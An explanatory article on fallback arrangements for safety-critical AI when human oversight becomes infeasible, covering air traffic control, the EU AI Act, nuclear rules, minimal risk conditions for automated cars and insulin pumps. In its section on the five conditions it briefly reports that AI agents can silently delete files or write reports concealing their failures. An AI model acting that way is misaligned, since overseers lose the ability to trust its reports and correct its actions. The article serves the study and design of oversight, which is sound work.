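# Fallback modes for safety-critical AI when human oversight is infeasible

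## How people oversee AI in safety-critical work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system while it runs and stepping in when it looks likely to cause harm. Hospitals, carmakers and air traffic services use AI, or plan to, in jobs where a mistake can kill, and regulators count on a person, the overseer, to catch the system's errors. Oversight is infeasible when even a competent and properly equipped person could not carry it out, for example because the system has stopped working altogether or acts faster than anyone could follow. People's safety then depends on a fallback, the arrangement that takes over when the normal system, or the normal oversight of it, fails.

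The simplest fallback is to switch the AI system off and do the job by hand. Radiologists can read head scans themselves if a tool that flags bleeding is switched off for an afternoon. But in air traffic control, the fallback has to work while traffic keeps moving, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while someone restarts a computer.

### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer's job in detail. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. Those people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene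 when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

An overseer differs from a "human in the loop", who takes part in the decision itself. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways people take part in running AI systems, places the overseer outside a running and possibly autonomous process to supervise and correct it. The overseer must also be systematically prepared, be genuinely able to act, and serve to reduce risk, and having someone present does not by itself meet any of these requirements.

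Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. Monitoring must meet three conditions to work, and the intervention that follows must meet two more.

| Activity | Precondition | Question | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Information availability | Does the overseer have the right information, in time? | Hidden or late cues, or cues scattered across several systems |
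| Monitoring | Information detection | Can the overseer notice the cues that matter? | Poor displays, too little time to look, lapses of attention, gaps in training |
| Monitoring | Information interpretation | Does the overseer read the cues correctly? | Prior beliefs, biased judgement, fear of the cost of a wrong call |
| Intervening | Oversight capability | Is the overseer able to act? | Lack of authority, skill or willingness, a mistaken picture of the situation, poor coordination |
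| Intervening | Intervention feasibility | Does an action exist that would work here and now? | Too little time, too much effort, an intervention more dangerous than the problem |

Suppose a warning tool flags two aircraft on converging paths. The controller needs the position data behind the alert to be current, has to notice the alert among the other colours and sounds in the room, and must judge whether it is genuine. If the tool also proposes a solution that looks bad, the controller needs the authority to ignore it and another instruction that a pilot can still fly in the time left. Whether such an instruction exists depends very little on the controller. Better training may save a few seconds, but it cannot create a safe manoeuvre when the aircraft's positions and paths no longer allow one.

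The two preconditions for intervening build on earlier work by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argues that overseers are effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. In their example of lost self-control, a person watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, and the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The oversight fails even though nobody is negligent. Sterz and colleagues hold that a well-meaning overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the result, but Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations may still scapegoat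 that person.

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots individual bad outputs and overrides them. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Fallback relies mostly on handover, which is in principle the least demanding of the three. But the person must still know what is going on when they take control, and long stretches of passive monitoring make it hard to stay informed.

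### Air traffic control in three layers

Air traffic services divide airspace into sectors. Controllers use radar and flight strips, which list the details of each flight, to guide the aircraft in their sector and hand them over to the next sector at the boundary. They can change departure times, arrival times and routes, and have the authority to instruct pilots to follow these changes. Supervisors monitor the load across several sectors and can split a sector that becomes too busy or merge neighbouring ones when traffic is light.

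In the air traffic control example that Gaube and colleagues work through, AI forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, predicts collisions and recommends conflict-free routes. These tools spare controllers from simulating flight paths in their heads, but controllers have to know how the tools can fail. A tool may work from incorrect input, resolve one conflict by creating another, or recommend a route without information that the controller has.

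No single person can guard against all of this, so the framework splits oversight into at least three layers. Controllers and their supervisors handle real-time oversight. For controllers, this is hardly separate from using the software, since they oversee it each time they accept or reject one of its suggestions. A surge of traffic that overwhelms a controller therefore undermines both jobs. When traffic is manageable, controllers can adjust a recommendation, override it, check with a pilot or supervisor, call technical support, or temporarily disable an AI function and return to manual procedures.

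Gaube and colleagues give two different accounts of who may switch a tool off. They first give both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable any malfunctioning system. Later, they say that controllers make the immediate decisions for their sectors, while supervisors decide whether a system is on or off. Either rule could work, but control room staff need to know which one applies. In the same example, Gaube and colleagues identify unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as a way for oversight to fail.

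Systemic oversight works over days and weeks. Experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers study logs, replay incidents, look for error patterns that recur across sectors, and retrain or redesign the software. In most organisations, a change has to go through testing, often several weeks of simulation without an incident, before controllers use it. Systemic oversight can also involve immediate action after a serious safety event. The only example Gaube and colleagues give is a switch to the backup system, so the controller at the screen may not be the one who decides to fall back.

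In compliance oversight, auditors, safety assurance staff and compliance officers check whether the other two layers follow regulations and internal rules. They can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system or a person. Some checks are continuous and others are scheduled, with extra ones after serious incidents.

Gaube and colleagues briefly discuss infeasible oversight, which they write is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. For serious situations such as an unusable control system, many organisations keep a basic backup with just enough functions for all aircraft to land safely as soon as possible. Different procedures apply while the backup is in use because overseeing the controllers becomes harder. Workload studies, task analysis and incident investigations can reveal under what conditions oversight is infeasible. Controllers and ground staff use the findings to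 restrict operations, developers and vendors use them to redesign the software, and regulators may change certification requirements in response.

This is a sketch written by co-authors who know the field to show how to fill in a template. It gives no incident count to support "almost unheard of" and doesn't describe a particular backup. It also treats two different problems as one. When a control system becomes unusable, its AI tools may well be unavailable too, and it gets harder to supervise the people who carry on without them. An AI tool that keeps running while nobody can check it is a different emergency, and a backup helps there only if a person or another system activates it.

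### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

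Article 14 thus assumes that a safe state exists and that a person can call for it, and it contains no instruction for when nobody can. The closest provision is in the robustness rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so resilience is required but a backup is optional. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when anomalies occur or when it leaves preset boundaries, which means these mechanisms need not wait for an overseer.

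As of December 2026, neither duty applies. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

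For aviation, the July regulation added a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law. When the Commission writes rules under those articles for AI safety components, it must take into account the part of the AI Act containing Articles 14 and 15. This is weaker than having to apply that part, so much depends on the detailed rules. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a first proposal for them in November 2025. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation.

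### Why failures of conventional software matter

Most documented outages in air traffic control involve conventional software, not AI, which is still being introduced into control rooms. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation chiefs, EASA (2026) listed assistance to controllers among the applications the industry is exploring, and expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Gaube and colleagues write about the AI tools as though they were already ordinary equipment, which they probably are not yet in many places.

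The older failures are still relevant to AI because controllers face much the same problem whichever kind of program stops. Aircraft are still in the air, and the controllers have lost a function they relied on. How long they can manage without it depends on the traffic, the backup and how well practised they are at working by hand. Gaube and colleagues point out that AI tools also have to connect to radar, communication and data-processing systems that are sometimes decades old. A fault in this older equipment can cut off an AI tool's data.

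The comparison is weaker for a system that keeps running but gives wrong answers. A machine-learning system's performance depends heavily on its data, and EASA notes that its behaviour may be hard to specify fully and may shift when the operating context changes. Conventional software can also give wrong answers, but the record consists largely of outages. It is better evidence of what happens when a tool becomes unavailable than of what happens when it keeps giving plausible but bad advice, so conclusions about the second case need more caution.

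## What makes oversight infeasible

Oversight is infeasible when even a competent and properly equipped person could not carry it out under the conditions at hand. This differs from ineffective oversight, which such a person could have carried out but which failed to reduce the risk. Training, extra staff and better procedures can repair ineffective oversight but do little when oversight is infeasible. In that case, an organisation has to redesign the system, slow the operation down or provide a fallback that works without the overseer.

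### Where the line falls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar distinction for manual actions that operators take during fires at nuclear power plants. Its guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) calls an action feasible if analysis and demonstration show that operators can perform it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can also repeat it dependably under somewhat varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

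Human oversight of AI can also be possible but unreliable. A controller might catch one bad recommendation in three, which is too few to rely on for an aircraft's safety. The NRC's remedy for unreliable actions is to allow enough extra time for delays caused by a stiff valve, smoke, noise or a slower crew.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows how hard it can be to tell when oversight becomes infeasible. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided, killing all 71 people on board, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The control centre in Zurich was running its radar in a fallback mode because of overnight maintenance. Its main telephone line and the alert that warns controllers of converging aircraft were both down. Without that alert, the rules required wider spacing between aircraft. To maintain that spacing, the controller had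 to instruct the Tupolev's crew at least 90 seconds before the crash, but first did so 44 seconds before, the trade outlet AIN reported in *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

Investigators still found the radar's fallback mode "sufficient to ensure safe flight operations", according to the case summary *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*. They also examined the staffing, because one controller was handling all of the centre's traffic. The task may well have been too much for any one person that night, but a second controller could have shared the load, and the definition concerns the role as an organisation ought to staff and equip it. By that standard the oversight was ineffective, and the degraded radar was a system failure that a properly staffed team could have handled.

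Autonomy by design differs from infeasible oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe insulin pumps that adjust a diabetic person's background dose while the person sleeps. The designers decided in advance that the algorithm would work alone during those hours, with alarms to wake the user. Oversight is infeasible here only if the pump's safety depends on the sleeping user noticing an error that triggers no alarm.

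Oversight can be expensive and still be feasible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, notes that oversight can cost so much that it undermines the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own. The paper treats this as a separate problem from impossibility. That distinction is right, because a company with a tight budget has an incentive to treat expensive oversight as impossible.

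### The five conditions

An overseer needs information, understanding, the power to act, attention and time. Oversight becomes infeasible when one of these is missing and no better overseer could supply it.

Even when a person approves everything, they can lack information that more diligence would not reveal. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in a command the agent issues later. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that agents can also delete files silently or write reports that conceal their failures.

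People can fail to understand what an AI agent is doing even when they have all the information. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce long reasoning traces, tool calls and exchanges with other software, all faster than a user can read them. In practice, the user may be unable to answer simple questions, such as why the agent changed its plan.

An overseer's power to act depends on what an intervention can still change. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks (returning a system to an earlier state) may not work on agents, and that irreversible actions may make effective control impossible. In air traffic control, a stop switch can halt the software but cannot undo a turn an aircraft has already made.

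Attention is the hardest of the five to classify. Sterz and colleagues describe a fleet monitor whose mind wanders because nothing ever happens, which is a normal human limit. Users of AI agents can get so many approval requests that they stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Either job may be infeasible as designed, but shorter shifts or fewer, better-chosen requests could make it feasible. An organisation should try these changes before concluding that nobody can do the work.

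Oversight that is feasible in the first year may also become infeasible later, once few competent people are left. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

### The time test

Oversight can work only if the overseer can finish four steps before harm occurs:

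detecting + understanding + deciding + acting < time remaining before harm

The time needed to act includes the time until the intervention takes effect. An overseer may only have to say a word or press a button, but an aircraft still has to move in response. The NRC likewise counts the time spent fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking the result.

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool recommends a climb that puts one airliner on a head-on course with another at the same altitude. Each flies at 480 knots, so the gap closes at 16 nautical miles a minute.

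| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detecting: the controller notices the conflict | 10 |
| Understanding: the controller confirms that it is real | 15 |
| Deciding: the controller chooses a safe instruction | 10 |
| Acting: the controller speaks, the pilot repeats the instruction, and the aircraft moves clear | 35 |
| Total | 70 |

If the aircraft are 24 miles apart when the mistake takes effect, the controller has 90 seconds and passes the test with 20 seconds to spare. Two garbled radio calls of 10 seconds each would use up that margin, so the oversight is feasible but hardly reliable. At 16 miles the controller has 60 seconds and fails. A better display might save a few seconds in detecting and understanding the mistake, but even a controller who did everything up to the radio call instantly would need 35 seconds, so no controller could succeed if the aircraft were less than about nine miles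 apart.

Whether oversight counts as feasible depends on the point from which available time is measured. The NRC measures it from the cue that prompts an action. That suits a plant with fire alarms, but it makes oversight look more feasible than it is when an AI system gives no cue until the damage is under way. For AI, it is safer to measure from when the error occurs and count the time before anyone notices it as detection time.

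Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically in faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, with no need for human intervention in that time (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). The rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to err just after trouble starts, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. ONR did not derive the 30-minute figure from measurements of how fast operators work.

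ONR accepts that some tasks need less time. A crane driver is already in control of the load, can see the few things that might go wrong, and always has the same safe response, which is to stop. Air traffic controllers are just as engaged in their work, and a 30-minute rule would exclude most of what they do. But they have no equivalent of stopping the crane, so they still need time to find an instruction that works.

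### A system that is gone and a system that runs on

When a control system becomes unusable, the controllers who take over its work are hard to supervise. Gaube and colleagues do not explain why, but their account of normal operations suggests that the same failure could take down the dashboards supervisors use to see how busy each sector is. Controllers working by hand also have less time to tell a supervisor that they are struggling.

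When an AI system runs too fast or too opaquely for anyone to follow, the emergency is harder to recognise than a system failure, which is usually obvious within moments. The system keeps producing recommendations, most of them perhaps good, so the loss of oversight may go unnoticed for hours, especially if overseers keep clicking "accept".

If the overseers cannot tell that a safety-critical AI system has gone wrong, an automatic monitor may have to stop or confine it. Stopping it leaves the controllers without the tool, just as a crash would. An organisation that plans for a runaway system therefore also needs a plan for operating without it.

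### Three hard cases

Even with perfect information, whether an overseer can intervene within two seconds depends on the action required. A driver with a foot near the brake may be able to start braking in that time, but a controller could not finish a sentence on the radio.

Oversight also fails the time test when the overseer has an hour but no way to judge the output, because someone who can never understand it will not do so within the hour. In practice, people rely on proxies. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Approval on that basis may be recorded as oversight without reducing the risk much.

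An overseer can reject any output that nobody can verify. This works when rejection is harmless, as with a proposed change to a website, but it makes the AI useless for those outputs. An air traffic controller who rejects an unverifiable route must still separate two converging aircraft. An independent tool that simulates the route could make oversight feasible again by giving the controller a predicted outcome to judge.

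The third case is a group of AI agents interacting at machine speed. Errors can arise between agents, such as when one fails to pass on information that another needs, and checking each agent separately would miss these errors. *Regulating AI Agents* says effective oversight is difficult at this speed and scale, and Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible. They suggest adding containment, with guardrails in place before deployment.

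Even when a person cannot follow every action, they may still be able to watch totals, such as how much money the agents have spent or how many files they have changed, and halt the whole group when a total passes a limit. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the agents can do before the total changes. An organisation that calls its agents "overseen" should therefore specify whether someone follows every action or only watches totals.

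The evidence on agents is limited, and some of this literature sounds more confident than that evidence warrants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on AI oversight is conceptual or uses controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to look at how people oversee AI systems in real settings. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people working with an agent outperformed the agent alone, though this benefit depends on people being able to find and react to errors. Those studies mostly concern computer tasks that can wait for the user, so they provide little evidence about agents that act faster than anyone can read.

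The presence of an approval button does not show how well human oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring what overseers detect, how well and quickly they intervene, their mental load, and whether the situation recovers.

### Whether such a system should run at all

A strict view holds that nobody should run a safety-critical AI system where oversight is infeasible. The argument has four premises:

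1. Errors by the system can cause serious harm.
2. Design and testing before use will not remove all of these errors.
3. Only people who monitor the system and intervene can bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
4. Under the conditions at hand, nobody can do this.

The risk is therefore unacceptable, and the system should not run under those conditions. The premise about testing is hard to dispute for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly, so no one can list every sequence of actions in advance, and that most organisations cannot afford thorough testing.

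The weak point is the claim that only people can deal with the remaining risk, to which aviation has a well-known counterexample. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident-lessons page from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts that radar-based control reduced mid-air collisions but did not eliminate them, so engineers developed collision-avoidance equipment for aircraft. The equipment issues instructions to climb or descend between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, whereas the controller in the illustration above needed 70 seconds. The risk of collision falls by a factor of 25 when both aircraft carry the equipment and both pilots follow its instructions, according to the safety bulletin *ACAS Safety Letter NOV* (2022).

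At Überlingen, the collision-avoidance equipment issued coordinated advisories to both crews at about the same time as the controller instructed one of them. That crew followed the controller instead of the advisory, and the aircraft collided. To prevent human intervention from defeating automatic protection in this way at nuclear plants, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects designs that let operators start a safety system but not cancel its correct action.

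A nominal human check can do harm even when nobody intervenes. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control. Managers who believe that someone is catching the errors have less reason to pay for protection that would actually catch them.

Collision avoidance is a limited precedent for AI, however. Pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre, and they often do not respond exactly as the equipment's designers expected, which reduces the safety benefit. For this reason, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from Europe's air traffic research programme, examines linking the equipment to the autopilot. The equipment also deals with one hazard and issues only vertical manoeuvres, so engineers can study its effect on collision risk. An AI tool that plans routes for a whole sector can make a much wider range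 of errors. The example supports using a narrow, well-tested protection alongside such a tool, but not trusting the tool to check itself.

The argument therefore needs a weaker third premise, that the remaining risk requires either people who can intervene in time or an independent protection with good evidence that it works. Where neither exists, the conclusion holds unless working without the AI would be even more dangerous. This exception can apply because controllers also make mistakes without the tool, but it needs evidence from comparable traffic, not just an operator's general confidence in the technology.

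Even then, an organisation has options besides running the system as planned or abandoning it. If a plant's safety case cannot support its claims about what operators will do, ONR expects the owner to change the design or the way the plant operates. An air traffic service could admit fewer aircraft to a sector that uses the tool, so that controllers have time to catch its errors. It would have to set that limit before the aircraft arrive, because those already in the sector stay there until they fly out or land.

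## What counts as a safe state

A fallback should bring a system into a safe state, a condition in which the risk stays acceptably low until help or repair arrives. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the car safety literature, in which a system in a safe state "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Neither definition requires the system to stop, because stopping is the right response for many machines but causes harm with others.

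### Stopping, carrying on, or carrying on with less

A fail-safe system stops performing its function after a fault and enters a safe state. The radiologists' tool for flagging bleeding can work this way. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a fault, because losing that function would itself be dangerous. A car's steering has to be fail-operational for at least as long as the car takes to stop. A fail-degraded system keeps working after a fault, but with reduced capability. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that loses part of its detection range and then drives only in conditions where the shorter range is enough.

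A machine's safe state can change with its situation. An airliner parked at the gate is safe with everything switched off. In flight it cannot be switched off safely, because it has to keep moving through the air to stay up, and that burns fuel. A holding pattern can therefore only be temporary, and someone has to keep the circling aircraft apart. The nearest safe state is on a runway, perhaps half an hour away, and everything the aircraft needs to get there has to work until it lands. Even an emergency system that lands a light aircraft by itself must first fly it to an airport.

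In air traffic control, the software and the job it supports need separate definitions of a safe state. Software that recommends routes can be fail-safe if controllers can separate the traffic by hand, but separation itself must be fail-operational, even if the software fails. Controllers can reduce traffic only gradually. An aircraft flying at 480 knots takes 15 minutes to cross a sector 120 nautical miles wide, so the sector still has traffic for that long after it closes to new arrivals, and neighbouring sectors have to absorb the flights it turns away. A basic backup for controllers therefore has to last until the aircraft already in the air have landed.

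### The minimal risk condition

An automated car can reach a safe state by stopping. J3016, a document from the standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels. It defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated driving system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions it was built for.

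A minimal risk condition is the one with the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high, so Brettin and colleagues distinguish it from a safe state. A car that loses its sensors at night may have no less risky option than stopping in the fast lane of a motorway, but its passengers are still in serious danger there.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 triggers for the manoeuvre that leads to this condition. Some are failures or sudden changes during normal driving, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or flash ice. Others arise when the vehicle reaches the edge of its design domain, or when something happens that its designers never considered.

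Once the vehicle has detected a trigger, it has to check whether the steering and brakes still have power, whether its sensors cover the next lane, and how close the traffic behind is. It then selects a place to stop, which the standard ISO 23793-1 classifies as either in the lane or on the road shoulder. The vehicle signals, slows down, changes lanes if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights.

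According to Brettin and colleagues, a car that brakes without regard to its surroundings has not met the requirement for reaching a safe state, even if it happens to end up somewhere safe. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that braking in a straight line can be unsafe.

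A 2026 paper by Brettin and colleagues describes an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its design domain and calls a remote driver, who steers it between the barriers. If the connection then drops, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and the automated system was not designed to drive there, so neither can be relied on to stop it safely. The paper proposes allowing remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can stop the car safely without the connection. The limits of that fallback would then determine where the car may go.

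### What German law and the UN rules require

Germany wrote the minimal risk condition into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) describes it as a state in which the vehicle stops in a place that is as safe as possible and switches on its hazard lights. The vehicle may do this by itself or on the instruction of its "technical supervision", a qualified person who monitors it remotely. If the radio link to that person breaks, or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must enter the minimal risk condition on its own. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, contains no instruction to stop when oversight is lost.

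The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026, requires the vehicle to constantly monitor the equipment it needs for driving. Any impairment that affects safety must lead to the minimal risk condition. After a defect, the vehicle must use an emergency driving function to reach that condition, travelling at walking pace with its hazard lights on once it has braked from normal speed.

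"As safe as possible" leaves open whether the test is what this vehicle could manage or what a well-designed one could have managed. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring someone to remove the stopped vehicle from the road immediately if it endangers traffic. Under German law, a vehicle can therefore be in a minimal risk condition and still be a hazard.

The United Nations rules are newer and not yet in force. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the text of what will be Regulation No. 185 to the participating countries on 30 July. It takes effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of those countries object by then.

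Manufacturers will need audited safety management systems and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, UN News (2026) reported. The regulation is based more on this evidence and on monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests, the working group's Japanese co-chair said in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A parallel global technical regulation covers vehicles that still rely on a person to take over. If that person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT.

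The UN texts call this state a "mitigated risk condition". This is a weaker term, because a manoeuvre can mitigate a risk without reducing it to the lowest available level.

### Whether a live lane counts

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum level of safety. J3016 allows the condition to vary with the type of failure, the design domain and the circumstances. Smith objects that if the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can achieve at that moment, the system always achieves it. A car that can only stop in its own lane would then qualify as level 4. This would eliminate level 3, whose standard example has long been a car that cannot reliably reach the shoulder but stops if the driver does not respond.

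Smith's remedy is to split the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the vehicle can do given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in the driving system. The expected condition makes allowances for the road and for the rest of the vehicle, but none for the driving system. Three cases show the difference:

| What happens | Attainable condition | Expected condition | Has the driving system failed? |
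|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

The expected condition sets a minimum requirement that the vehicle stop outside the live lanes unless the road or a fault elsewhere in the vehicle prevents it. A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a stop in a live lane by citing its own failure to include an adequate backup power supply. After Waymo's robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power outage, Smith renewed the argument in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writing that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3.

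There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition flexible. Many city streets have no shoulder, and Kröger and Brettin consider stopping in the lane less critical there than on a motorway because speed differences are smaller. Moving a damaged car can also make things worse, since it might swerve into a faster lane. A manufacturer that fears being marked down for every stop in a lane might program its cars to attempt the shoulder too often. Smith also concedes that no clear line separates the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a robotaxi whose designers built everything together.

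Smith's version can accommodate the first two points. It excuses a stop in the lane where the road offers nothing better, and it still calls for a blinded car to do whatever is safest, even if that is stopping in the lane. Only the classification of the stop changes. The boundary problem remains, and regulators would probably have to settle it component by component. That seems acceptable, because a purely flexible definition can count a badly designed car's poor performance as a pass.

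The definition of a safe state also affects which incidents regulators hear about. SAE's *ADS* (April 2026), a comment on the draft UN regulation, noted that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach a minimal risk condition but not a stop in an unsafe location, which the draft did not define. There is time to add a definition, since the UN working group expects at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

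### Comparing risk over time

A dangerous position may be tolerable for ten seconds and a fairly safe one intolerable for a day. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. The last two can be combined into a simple comparison:

risk of an option = the sum, over its stages, of risk per minute × minutes in that stage

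Suppose an automated car on a motorway loses some of its sensors 300 metres before an emergency refuge. A recovery crew will arrive in 30 minutes. The car can stop where it is or continue to the refuge at a walking pace of 100 metres a minute. The risks below are invented and expressed as chances in a million of a serious crash.

| Option | Stage | Risk per minute | Minutes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
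| Stop now | Standing in the lane | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Drive to the refuge | Crawling along the lane | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| | Standing in the refuge | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| | Total for this option | | 30 | 207 |

Crawling to the refuge is three times as dangerous per minute as standing still, but it carries about a third of the total risk because it takes much less time. Stopping at once would be better if the refuge were more than about 970 metres away, or if a patrol could close the lane within about nine minutes.

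A fleet operator has to consider how often such stops happen. If 10,000 cars each made one such stop a year, stopping in the lane would lead to about six serious crashes a year and driving to the refuge to about two. Driving to the refuge is the better option for each car, but two serious crashes a year may still be unacceptable for the fleet. In that case, the operator has to make the stops rarer or keep the cars off that road.

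The sum is imperfect because risk per minute is rarely constant. The first seconds after a sudden stop, while the cars behind are still braking, may be the most dangerous. A car with broken sensors also can't reliably estimate how dangerous it would be to keep driving. Engineers would have to work out most of these figures in advance, for each type of road and fault, and give the car a simple rule to follow.

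### A level crossing, an insulin pump and a half-finished change

A car stopped on a level crossing with its hazard lights on is stable and stationary. The risk is almost nil until a train comes and then close to certain, so an average per minute is misleading. The danger depends on whether the car can get clear before the next train. Driving 10 metres at walking pace takes six seconds. Even if this were a hundred times as dangerous per minute as the crawl in the motorway example, it would add a risk of only 600 in a million, far less than the risk of waiting half an hour on a busy line.

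Smith's floor does not fully solve this case. Under it, a car that stops on the tracks has failed if the cause was a software fault, but has met the expected condition if the driveshaft broke, even though the passengers are in the same danger. They need to get out and the railway has to stop the trains, so the safe state depends on people and equipment outside the car. It would be better to keep the car from entering the crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

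Switching off is not a safe fallback for automated insulin delivery. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. If the sensor fails, the algorithm could keep dosing on the last reading, but an outdated high reading could lead to a dangerous overdose while the person sleeps. Switching off the pump would prevent this overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. Such systems therefore generally revert to a background rate set in advance for that person, who then checks their glucose with a finger-prick test and doses for meals manually.

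An insulin pump that returns to a preset rate when its dosing algorithm fails has a fail-degraded design, and its safety depends on when the failure happens. If the algorithm had just paused the insulin because glucose was falling, restarting the preset rate could push glucose lower still. Insulin already in the body also keeps working for hours. The preset rate is a reasonable temporary fallback, provided that an alarm wakes the user to check. If nobody responds, the system cannot determine whether the preset rate is appropriate that night.

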